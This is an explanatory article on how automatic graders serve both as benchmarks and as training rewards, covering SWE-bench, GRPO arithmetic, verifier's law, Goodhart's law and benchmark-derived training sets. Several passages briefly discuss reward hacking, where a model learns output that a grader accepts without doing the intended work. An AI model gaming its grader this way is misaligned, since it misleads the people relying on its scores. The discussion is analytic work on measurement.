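# How Verifiable Benchmarks and Verifiable-Reward Training Shape Each Other

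## Automatic graders as tests and as training rewards

An automatic grader, or verifier, is a program that checks whether an answer or a piece of work is correct, without a person looking at it. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use graders for testing and for training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models, and a verifiable benchmark is one that a grader scores. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a task several times, a grader marks each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

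Automatic graders are appealing for both testing and training because a program can mark attempts with little effort, as often as anyone likes. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), who introduced the programming benchmark *SWE-bench*, wrote that test tasks have to be hard enough to stump current models, while the models' answers have to be easy to verify. This requirement excludes plenty of work that is hard both to do and to check.

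### Three kinds of grader

In mathematics, the usual grader checks only the final answer, not the reasoning that led to it. The model writes its answer in an agreed place, typically inside a box command in the typesetting language LaTeX, and the grader compares it with a stored correct answer. In the standard set-up, described in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The grader has to recognize equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5. For one batch of training data, the Chinese company DeepSeek used sympy, a Python algebra library, to parse and compare expressions, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on the reasoning model of that name.

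For code, the grader is a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run part of the code on a known input and check the output. Someone has to write these tests, and if they cover too few cases, wrong programs pass. DeepSeek wanted to grade solutions to 7,655 programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public, so its researchers prompted an older model to write programs that generate test inputs. They discarded the tests that known correct solutions failed, then kept the ones that caught known wrong solutions. A pass still shows only that the program behaved correctly on the inputs in the set.

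It is difficult to determine whether a proof in ordinary prose is correct, and DeepSeek left proofs out of its reinforcement learning data for this reason. Formal proofs, which are written in a language such as Lean or Isabelle, can be graded by a program called a proof checker. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the same company, reports a test graded this way in Isabelle, in which a model with no extra mathematical training proved 21.7% of the problems. The proof checker covers the whole argument and not just the last line, but it cannot determine whether the formal statement matches the problem that people had in mind.

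### One task as a test item

SWE-bench is an example of a benchmark graded by unit tests. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported problem, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each code change and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

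One SWE-bench task comes from sympy. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a subset of 500 tasks screened by professional developers, reproduces it as an example of a good task. A user had reported that kernS, a function that turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" with an error about a variable used before it was given a value. The model receives the text of this issue and the repository (all of the project's code) as it stood just before the human fix. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a maintainer of the project would have had the same information.

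The grader has a hidden test from the original pull request, which checks that kernS returns the expression 2*x/(x-1) when given that text. This is called a fail-to-pass test because it fails on the broken code and passes once the bug is fixed. The grader also has regression tests, or pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after the human fix. They are meant to catch a patch that fixes kernS but breaks something else. The median SWE-bench task has 51 of them.

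Marking a patch is then mechanical:

1. A script resets the repository to its starting state and installs it.
2. The script adds the hidden tests, and then the model's patch.
3. It runs the tests and converts the log into a list of test names, each with a pass or a fail.
4. The task counts as resolved if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test has passed. A test missing from the log counts as a failure.

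The script gives no partial credit, so a patch that passes 51 of 52 tests scores the same as no patch. But the patch doesn't have to resemble the human fix, because the script checks only whether the tests pass.

A model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. The best model in the 2023 paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, scored 1.96% on the full set. By February 2026, the best score on the screened subset had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In that post, OpenAI said it would no longer report scores on the benchmark because of faulty tests and leaked solutions.

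### The same task as a reward

The kernS package can be used for training as well as testing. It contains a task, a working copy of the software in which a model can act, and a grader, and anyone can reset it and run it again. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a package an environment, and *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) uses that word for SWE-bench's combination of installed project, test commands and scoring scripts. To train a model on the task, a developer runs the same tests on the model's patch and sends the resulting 1 or 0 to a training algorithm.

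*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from verifiable-reward training, describes training a model on about 280 SWE-bench instances. The model issued commands, read the output and edited files in a container with no internet connection, then submitted its work. The reward was 1 if the work passed a final run of the test suite and 0 otherwise. The researchers write that they did not succeed at the task, and they partly blame the difficulty of the set-up. Larger efforts have done better. DeepSeek's training data included about 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub issues, each with unit tests, and the Chinese coding model Qwen3-Coder trained across 20,000 environments in parallel, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025).

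### From reward to changed model

A training algorithm uses rewards of 1 or 0 to calculate how to change the model. The most common one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeekMath introduced. Suppose a model attempts the kernS task eight times. The attempts differ because a language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and draws each token at random from a set of probabilities. Two of the eight patches pass all the tests and six do not, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

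GRPO judges each attempt against the others in its group. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The passing attempts lie 0.75 above the mean and the failing ones 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each attempt then gets a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

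For a passing attempt this comes to 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and for a failing one to −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

The update changes the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its probabilities. For each attempt, the algorithm calculates which small change in the parameters would make that sequence of tokens more likely, multiplies the change by the advantage, and averages the results over the group. The two passing attempts have positive advantages, so the update raises their probability, and it lowers the probability of the six failed attempts, whose advantages are negative. All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so a pointless detour in a passing attempt is reinforced as much as the line that fixed the bug. The increases and decreases for detours can roughly cancel only over many groups, if detours appear about as often in failed attempts as in passing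 ones. DeepSeek's version also limits how far a single update can move the model and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy.

The model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question. That is more than five million attempts to mark, which helps explain why the marker has to be a program.

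The size of the push depends on how many attempts in the group pass:

| Passing attempts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if passed | Advantage if failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | none |

Training strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard task and strongly discourages a lone failure on an easy one. In the last row, every reward equals the mean, so the formula would divide zero by zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, call a group learnable only if the standard deviation of its rewards is above zero, and the training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum*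 (2025) filters out groups that do not qualify. Training therefore requires both a grader and a model that can solve the task some of the time.

This arithmetic uses only the verdict on the result, not the quality of the reasoning. Wen and colleagues prove that GRPO still favours attempts with correct reasoning on average, provided that the groups are large enough and that correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. The second condition is plausible for most mathematics problems, but it depends on the tasks and the grader, and it is less plausible when bad work passes the test easily.

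### How RLVR differs from other training

Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, teaches the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining does not label answers as right or wrong, so the model learns to predict common mistakes in the same way it learns to predict true statements.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually comes later in training, takes its rewards from a second neural network, the reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. Its score is the reward. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a fully open recipe for training models after pretraining, describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the same procedure with a verification function in place of the reward model.

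DeepSeek used rule-based graders instead of reward models for mathematics, code and logic because its researchers had found that reward models are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce output that scores well without being good. They had no such grader for creative writing, editing and role-play, so they kept reward models for those tasks. They used these models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use risked more hacking.

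*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes RLVR as an improvement on RLHF because it does not need human feedback. No human feedback is needed when the reward is assigned, but people still supplied much of what the grader depends on. In the kernS example, a sympy contributor wrote the test for the project's own purposes.

### A short history

DeepSeekMath introduced GRPO in February 2024, but its rewards came from a trained reward model, not a grader. That November, Lambert and colleagues named RLVR. They used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and noted that others had already trained models on answer matching and on feedback from running code. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), OpenAI's o1, also from 2024, was the first model to show that reinforcement learning could produce reasoning at large scale. DeepSeek-R1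 combined GRPO with automatic graders in January 2025 and published the method, which other developers adopted over the rest of the year. By December, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a review excerpted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). *The Past Is Not Past* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant paradigm.

### What a rising score means

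Tests and training rewards can overlap closely. Lambert and colleagues trained on problems from the training portion of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and held out the test problems, but they graded attempts with the benchmark's own grading logic. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training rewarded final answers that matched a stored one. During that training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a number, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

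Developers once used automatic graders only to measure models they had built by other means. Now they also use the graders' scores as rewards in training. When the score goes up, how much has the model improved at the work people want from it, including work that no program can grade?

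## Why a shared grader could concentrate and inflate progress

If the same kind of program marks both tests and training attempts, AI may improve fastest at work that programs can mark, and test scores may rise faster than ability at other work. Karpathy and another AI researcher, Jason Wei, both made versions of this argument in 2025.

### Verifier's law

Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, begins by observing that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. For other tasks, the two take similar effort, and checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet is easy to propose but would take years to test.

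People can make answers easier to check by doing some work in advance. An answer key lets anyone mark a competition problem instantly, and good unit tests let people check code without reading it.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". It adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability down into five properties:

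1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: a grader can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

According to Wei, virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and a benchmark without them would be unlikely to become popular. Most lack the fifth because they mark each answer as right or wrong. Wei suggests averaging the results over many examples. This works well for a test, where 500 pass-or-fail results give a fine-grained score. It helps less in training on a hard task, because eight failed attempts at the kernS bug all score 0 even if one nearly fixed it. *What Broke & Why* describes this as "a cliff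 with no gradient to climb" and recommends continuous rewards wherever possible.

Wei's explanation for the law is that a fast, reliable grader lets a developer make many informative updates to a model. The main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. Wei points out that AlphaEvolve can harmlessly "overfit" to such a problem because people want the solution to that one problem. A benchmark item is different because nobody needs its solution. The kernS bug, for example, has already been fixed, so a pass matters only as evidence of whether the model can fix other bugs.

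### Benchmarks as training targets

Karpathy's *Verifiability* (2025) gives three conditions for a task that a model can practise: the environment must be resettable, so a new attempt can start; efficient, so the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automatic process can score each one. SWE-bench tasks meet all three. For tasks that don't meet these conditions, Karpathy writes, developers have to hope that skills generalize from other training, or fall back on weaker methods such as imitation. Karpathy and Wei both expect jagged capabilities, meaning very uneven ability across tasks that a person would find similarly hard.

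A month later, in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) criticized benchmarks on these grounds. Because they are "almost by construction verifiable environments", models can be trained to do well on them with RLVR, or with weaker methods that use synthetic data. Karpathy writes that "training on the test set is a new art form", and describes teams at AI companies building training environments close to a benchmark's tasks, so that the model's ability rises sharply around those tasks.

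Karpathy gives no figures, so his charge rests on his experience as an insider. What he describes could happen without anyone copying test answers. A company could keep every SWE-bench task out of its training data, train on thousands of other GitHub bugs with the same kind of grader, and still raise its score. Some of that rise would be real skill at fixing bugs. Whether the score misleads depends on what people think it measures.

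The review also calls RLVR rewards objective and "non-gameable", which is too strong. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a small reasoning model, warns that if a grader accepts shortcuts, the model can learn them instead of the intended reasoning. *What Broke & Why* says more carefully that a rule-based reward is hard to game when what it checks is the same as the goal.

### Why one task suits both uses

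Suppose a model passes a task with probability p, and the reward is 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is then p. Squaring 1 or 0 gives the same number, so the mean squared reward is also p. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, which is p − p², or p(1 − p). In the kernS example, the variance was 0.1875. The variance is largest when the model passes half the time, and zero when it always passes or always fails.

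The same expression appears in the theory of exams. In the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, each test-taker has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. If ability rises by a small amount, the pass probability p rises by p(1 − p) times that amount, so p(1 − p) is the slope of the curve.

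A tester wants to know how precisely a result pins down θ. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which for a pass-or-fail item is the square of the slope divided by the variance of the result:

information = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

A trainer tries to raise θ by following the slope of the expected reward. The expected reward is p, so its slope is again p(1 − p). GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the signal to √(p(1 − p)). That curve is flatter, but it still peaks at p = 1/2 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. GRPO gives a lone success a large push, but the failures in the same group get only small ones, so the average size of a push is 0.66 with one pass in eight attempts, compared with 1.00 with four.

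The table shows how quickly a task loses its value for both purposes. The last column assumes a 500-item test in which the model passes every item at the same rate.

| Pass probability | p(1 − p) | Groups of 8 attempts with mixed results | Standard error of the ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% | 0.09 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.19 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 57% | 0.15 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.01 | 8% | 0.45 |

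When a model passes 99% of the time, only about one group in 13 contains anything to learn from. At that rate, a tester would need about 25 times as many items as at a 50% pass rate to measure ability equally well.

Researchers who train models and researchers who test them have adopted much the same remedy of choosing tasks of medium difficulty for the current model. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each mathematics problem 16 times and trained only on problems whose pass rate fell in a middle band, such as 20% to 80%. Ordinary GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on five benchmarks from 20.2 to 26.3. Filtering added another 4.2 points, and the filtered runs overtook ordinary GRPO with less than half as many updates.

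Their theory is weaker than their experiments. They present p(1 − p)/(2β²) as a lower bound on the distance between the starting model and the best model training could reach, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. But at p = 0.5 and β = 1, the formula gives 0.125 and the exact distance is 0.120, so the formula is not a lower bound. It is a good approximation only when β is large.

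On the testing side, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, simulated a model improving over 50 checkpoints on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The most informative items were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end. They then built a test that picks the most informative item for each model at each step. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this test gave steadier scores than a random selection of items and better predicted how models would rank on a related benchmark, with a fiftieth of the items.

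Grader errors do more harm as a model approaches a perfect score. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 2% of correct answers and never passes a wrong one. If the model is right half the time, about 2% of the failing marks are mistakes. If it is right 99% of the time, about two-thirds are, so the remaining failures mostly reflect the grader's faults, and penalties in training fall mostly on correct answers. The ZAYA1-8B report says that small grader errors can dominate the remaining training signal near saturation, and that learning often stalls. Its developers kept removing the easiest problems as the model improved.

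So when training pushes p towards 1 on a type of task, developers need new training tasks and testers need new test items at about the same time. Saturation is already common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation. At the other extreme, a task that no model can solve is useless for training with a pass-or-fail reward, but a benchmark designer may keep it for later models.

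The exact match between the two formulas also depends on the Rasch model's assumption that every item separates strong from weak models equally well. Hofmann and colleagues use a version that gives each item a discrimination a, which describes how steeply the pass rate rises with ability, and the information becomes a²p(1 − p). Many low-discrimination items turned out to have wrong labels. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), discrimination is also lowered by exposure, which means that a model has seen the item or a close copy in training. A weak model that has memorized the answer passes as easily as a strong one. An exposed item therefore raises the score and makes it less informative.

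### How measured progress can exceed true progress

Suppose people divide work into domains and want to know how much AI has improved overall. For each domain:

- w is its weight in the benchmarks.
- u is its weight in the work that matters.
- D is the true gain in ability.
- e is the part of the measured gain that comes from exposure.
- h is the part that comes from grader error, meaning the difference between what the grader accepts and what the people who want the work would accept.

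The weights w add up to 1, and so do the weights u. Writing Σ for a sum over domains:

measured progress = Σ w(D + e + h)

true progress = Σ uD

overstatement = Σ w(e + h) + Σ (w − u)D

The term Σ w(e + h) covers incorrect scores. The term Σ (w − u)D covers selection, where the scores may be correct but represent a different mix of work from the one people care about.

In a hypothetical example, benchmarks cover only gradable work, which is 30% of the work that matters. They show a gain of 40 points, of which 5 come from exposure and 5 from grader error.

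| | Gradable work | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark weight w | 100% | 0% |
| Weight in the work that matters u | 30% | 70% |
| True gain D | 30 | 10 |
| Exposure e | 5 | not measured |
| Grader error h | 5 | not measured |

True progress is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 points, but measured progress is 40, an overstatement of 24. Exposure and grader error account for 5 points each. Selection accounts for the other 14, since (1 − 0.3) × 30 + (0 − 0.7) × 10 = 21 − 7. If benchmark designers wrote entirely new items and perfected the grader, they would still report 30 points of progress instead of 16.

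The result depends heavily on transfer, meaning improvement on untrained tasks caused by training on other tasks. If the other work had gained nothing, true progress would be 9 points and the overstatement 31. If it had also gained 30 points, selection would be zero, leaving only the 10 points from exposure and grader error. Selection can be negative if hard-to-grade work improves faster than gradable work.

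Grader error can also have either sign, since a grader that rejects correct work understates ability. *Veritas* (2026), which introduces a system for writing graders automatically, reports both kinds of mistake on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The benchmark's official graders more often accepted wrong solutions, while the automatically written ones mainly rejected correct solutions. Because h is part of a gain, an error that adds the same amount to the scores before and after training cancels out, and only an error that grows between the two inflates the gain.

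The grader's error rate is likely to grow when the same grader supplies the reward, because training reinforces whatever the grader accepts. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic graders for robots, proposes measuring this by comparing the grader's error rates on attempts from before and after training. It also proposes dividing the gain that a separate panel finds by the gain that the training grader reports. In the illustration, a panel that regraded everything correctly would find 35 of the 40 points, a ratio of 0.875. Those 35 points would still include the 5 points from exposure, because a memorized correct answer is still correct.

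This arithmetic assumes that a point means the same thing in every domain, which isn't true in practice. Nobody knows how many points on SWE-bench equal a given improvement in legal advice or teaching. A software company would also choose different weights u from a hospital. The formula helps separate the causes, but it can't produce a single true figure for AI progress.

### Goodhart's law

The idea that a measure gets worse when people optimize for it is much older than RLVR. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that in monetary policy, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded this, and Marilyn Strathern popularized it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The best-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

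*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) expresses this as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. For benchmarks, the discrepancy is the sum of exposure, grader error and selection. If discrepancies follow a normal distribution, so that very large ones are extremely rare, the law is weak and high scores still tend to come with high values of G. If very large discrepancies are common enough, the law is strong, and among the top scores a higher M goes with a lower G. A trick that earned full marks on a whole test without doing any of the work would produce one of these very large discrepancies.

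Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, and each has a counterpart in benchmarks:

- **Regressional:** the measure is only partly correlated with the goal. The example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is choosing basketball players by height alone. Choosing the model with the highest score likewise favours models whose scores happen to overstate their ability.
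- **Extremal:** a correlation that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. Models that were good at coding tests may once have been good at most other things too, because both abilities came from the same general training. Heavy training on graded code could break that link, which would increase selection.
- **Causal:** someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Memorizing test answers does this, and the result is exposure.
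- **Adversarial:** someone games the measure. Reward hacking, which exploits grader error, has the same effect even though the model is only following its reward. Companies that build environments to resemble a benchmark may also belong here.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts saturation as another form of Goodhart's law in AI benchmarks, but saturation is a different problem from inflation. A score of 98% may be accurate and still be useless for telling two good models apart.

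Goodhart's law doesn't specify how quickly a measure will fail, and benchmarks have survived a lot of competitive pressure. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a book, covers why they worked and the crisis they now face. The traditional rule lets developers do anything they like with the training set, as long as they rank models on a separate test set. This protects against exposure if developers follow the rule. But the rule also lets them train on similar tasks with the same kind of grader, so it offers no protection against selection and little against faults that the training and test graders share.

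### Is verifier's law a tautology?

If "training" means RLVR, verifier's law is partly true by definition, since a task with no grader has no verifiable reward. Wei comes close to this reading by equating the ability to verify solutions with the ability to create a reinforcement learning environment. The prediction that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify is also hard to disprove, because anyone can declare that an unsolved task was never solvable. Elsewhere in the essay, Wei says that solvable problems with all five properties should be solved within the next few years. That forecast is testable if someone lists the solvable problems in advance.

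The law is more informative if it means that grader-based training works better than the alternatives, but that claim could turn out to be false. Developers can instead train models on human-written examples, the judgements of reward models, or rubrics, which are lists of marking criteria. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes the scores of ordinary reward models as coarse, brittle and prone to reward hacking, which supports Wei. But it also describes newer methods that adjust the rubric during training so that it keeps separating better answers from worse ones. If those methods caught up with RLVR, models would be about as easy to train on tasks without a conventional grader as on tasks with one.

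Wei supports verifier's law by arguing that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This fits the law, but the record would look the same if AI had improved equally at everything. A fair test would compare these benchmarks with hard-to-verify ones from the same years, but by Wei's account hardly any of those became popular.

"Proportional" is harder to defend. Wei gives no unit for verifiability or for ease of training, and doesn't say how to weigh the five properties against each other. For the low-noise property, though, there is a calculation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled GRPO with a grader that makes random mistakes, and summarized the grader's quality in one number:

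J = share of correct attempts it accepts − share of wrong attempts it accepts

A perfect grader has J = 1, and one that marks at random has J = 0. In the model, the pass rate rises towards 100% whenever J is above zero and falls towards zero whenever J is negative. As long as J stays positive, noise affects the speed of learning but not its end point. For example, a grader that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.6. By the model's equations, a language model that is right half the time would learn about 61% as fast with this grader as with a perfect one. Rad and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial noise, and accuracy on separate validation problems changed direction at J = 0, as predicted.

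With random noise, learning speed is roughly proportional to this one aspect of verifiability, while the final result hardly depends on it. Real graders also make systematic mistakes. If a set of unit tests always accepts one kind of wrong program, that kind earns full reward every time, even if the average error rate is low. Dividing attempts only into right and wrong leaves out this case, which matters most for inflation.

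Ease of training also depends on p, which has little to do with verifiability. A proof checker could grade attempts at an open conjecture quickly and without error, but that doesn't help a model that never succeeds. Continuous rewards help here. In the hexagon problem, any valid arrangement earns a score, so a system can start with a poor one and improve it. A more defensible version of the law is that, other things being equal, better graders make training easier for tasks the model can already do some of the time.

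The verifiability of a task can also change, as Wei's point about answer keys implies. *Veritas* goes further by having an AI agent write the graders. On all four benchmarks tested, these graders agreed with official verdicts more closely than graders from seven ordinary set-ups using the same underlying model. But *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that where people disagree about the right answer, no grader that always gives the same verdict can be perfectly accurate. If 70% of readers prefer one ending to a story and 30% prefer another, any fixed verdict is wrong for at least 30% of them.

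Developers can also use a language model as the checker, but the evidence that models find checking easier than solving is mixed. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports larger benefits from model checking on sudoku and some logic problems, which can be checked quickly, than on tasks such as matrix multiplication, which had no quick check in the tests. It also reports that models check most accurately on tasks they already solve well. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, and they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a model that approved every step without checking would be right about exactly the steps it had written correctly, making the two shares equal.

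### Verifiability or effort?

Companies' choices about what to train their models on could produce the same uneven progress. In a 2026 interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia, Karpathy said that users are at the mercy of whatever AI companies "happen to put into the mix", according to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. His example was chess, at which OpenAI's models improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A change in what OpenAI trained on can explain the timing of that improvement, but verifiability can't, because chess was just as easy to verify beforehand.

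The two explanations make different predictions:

| Situation | If verifiability matters most | If effort matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A company spends equally on a gradable task and a hard-to-grade one | The gradable task improves much more | Both improve by similar amounts |
| Someone builds a good grader for a task, and spending stays the same | Progress speeds up | Little changes |
| A company spends far more on a hard-to-grade task | Gains stay small | Gains are large |

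The effects of verifiability and effort are difficult to separate because companies tend to put more effort into domains they can grade. A company that can grade coding attempts for almost nothing has a reason to spend more on coding. Verifiability would then have its effect through that spending, and a study that compared only domains with equal spending would miss most of the effect. But businesses also pay for coding tools, there is a lot of public code to learn from, and the people who build AI models are programmers themselves. Any of these could have drawn investment to code even if it had been expensive to grade.

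The explanations also point to different remedies. If graders limit progress, better graders for medicine or teaching should speed it up in those fields. If effort limits progress, it depends on whether companies think those fields are worth the money. The p(1 − p) result doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because it describes how a model learns from a task after someone has built a grader and chosen to train on it. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement transfers to other work, and varying that amount moved the overstatement from 10 points to 31 in the illustration. Separating the two explanations would take experiments that hold training effort constant and change only the grader.

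## How benchmarks and training tasks are made from each other

Karpathy complained in 2025 that AI companies build training environments close to a benchmark's tasks, but gave no examples. Academic researchers had been doing this openly for about a year. They used SWE-bench's method to build new tasks from other software projects, trained models on those tasks, and reported how much the models' SWE-bench scores rose.

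### From benchmark to training set

SWE-bench came with about 19,000 training examples but no working copies of the software, so a model could imitate the human fixes but couldn't have its own fixes tested. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built tasks that came with working software. They ran SWE-bench's own extraction script on 358 Python projects, which produced 64,689 candidate tasks, and chose 11 projects to set up in full, which took about 200 hours of manual work. They used SWE-bench's validation script to confirm that each human fix passed more tests than the original code. The finished set, SWE-Gym, has 2,438 tasks, none from SWE-bench's 12 projects.

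Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the tasks, then fine-tuned an open model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, to imitate 491 attempts that passed the tests. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, the screened subset, rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. Part of the gain may come from learning basic agent skills, because before fine-tuning the model got stuck repeating the same action on 29.4% of the test tasks.

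SWE-Gym depends on bug reports and tests that people have written, and many code changes lack one or both. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) started instead from commits, the individual saved changes in a project's history. Where a commit had no suitable tests, they generated some that failed before the change and passed after it. A language model then used the failing tests to write a bug report. This produced 8,135 tasks, or 4,578 after the researchers removed projects that also appear in SWE-bench.

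*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) makes tasks by adding bugs to working code instead of collecting real bugs. The researchers got 128 projects working, then had a language model rewrite a function or undo an old pull request, or had a script make a mechanical change such as deleting a loop. Each change that broke a previously passing test became a task, graded by that test. They made 50,137 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one author's time, although that budget covered bug reports for only 10,000 of them. They excluded the 12 projects used in SWE-bench.

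| Training set | Tasks | Source of the bugs | Attempts imitated | SWE-bench Verified, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | Reported bugs in 11 projects | 491 | 7.0% → 20.6% |
| R2E-Gym | 8,135 (4,578 used) | Past code changes | 3,321 | 7.0% → 34.4% |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | Mostly bugs inserted on purpose | 5,016 | 6.8% → 40.2% |

All three results are for 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder models. Models trained on the larger sets did better, but the later projects also used more attempts, and SWE-smith's attempts came from a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tests only selected which attempts to imitate, so none of these results comes from RLVR. The gains therefore combine practice on SWE-bench's format with what the student model learned from a stronger one.

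It's less clear how closely a training task has to resemble the test. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model separately on each of SWE-smith's main kinds of bug. Bugs made by undoing pull requests, which are the most like SWE-bench, gave the best score at 9.2%, but two other kinds reached 8.8% and 8.6%, well within the margin of error. Bugs that a language model was asked to insert gave only 5.7%. Jain and colleagues found that generated bug reports trained a model about as well as real ones, with scores of 27.8% and 28.0% respectively. But *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that SWE-smith's data trained a slightly worse model than SWE-Gym's much smaller set, and concludes that real data is more effective. These findings are compatible if the realism of the bug matters more than the wording of the report.

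The SWE-smith paper also reports that training can specialize a model in particular software projects with only a minor loss of performance elsewhere. A developer could therefore raise a model's SWE-bench score by training it on new bugs in the 12 projects that SWE-bench covers.

John Yang and Carlos Jimenez, who led the SWE-bench paper, also co-wrote SWE-smith, which makes training tasks. The practice has grown well beyond these experiments. The model in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* went from 22.0% to 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). That is about three times the number of bug-fixing problems in DeepSeek-R1's training data.

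Mathematics had this arrangement before coding did. Pan and colleagues point to MATH and GSM8K (a set of school word problems) as datasets that serve for both training and evaluation. Lambert and colleagues, for example, reused MATH's grading logic as a reward. *WorkGenesis* (2026) now does something similar for office work, using language models to invent workplace scenarios, write the supporting files and marking criteria, evaluate the results and generate training examples.

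### One package for testing and training

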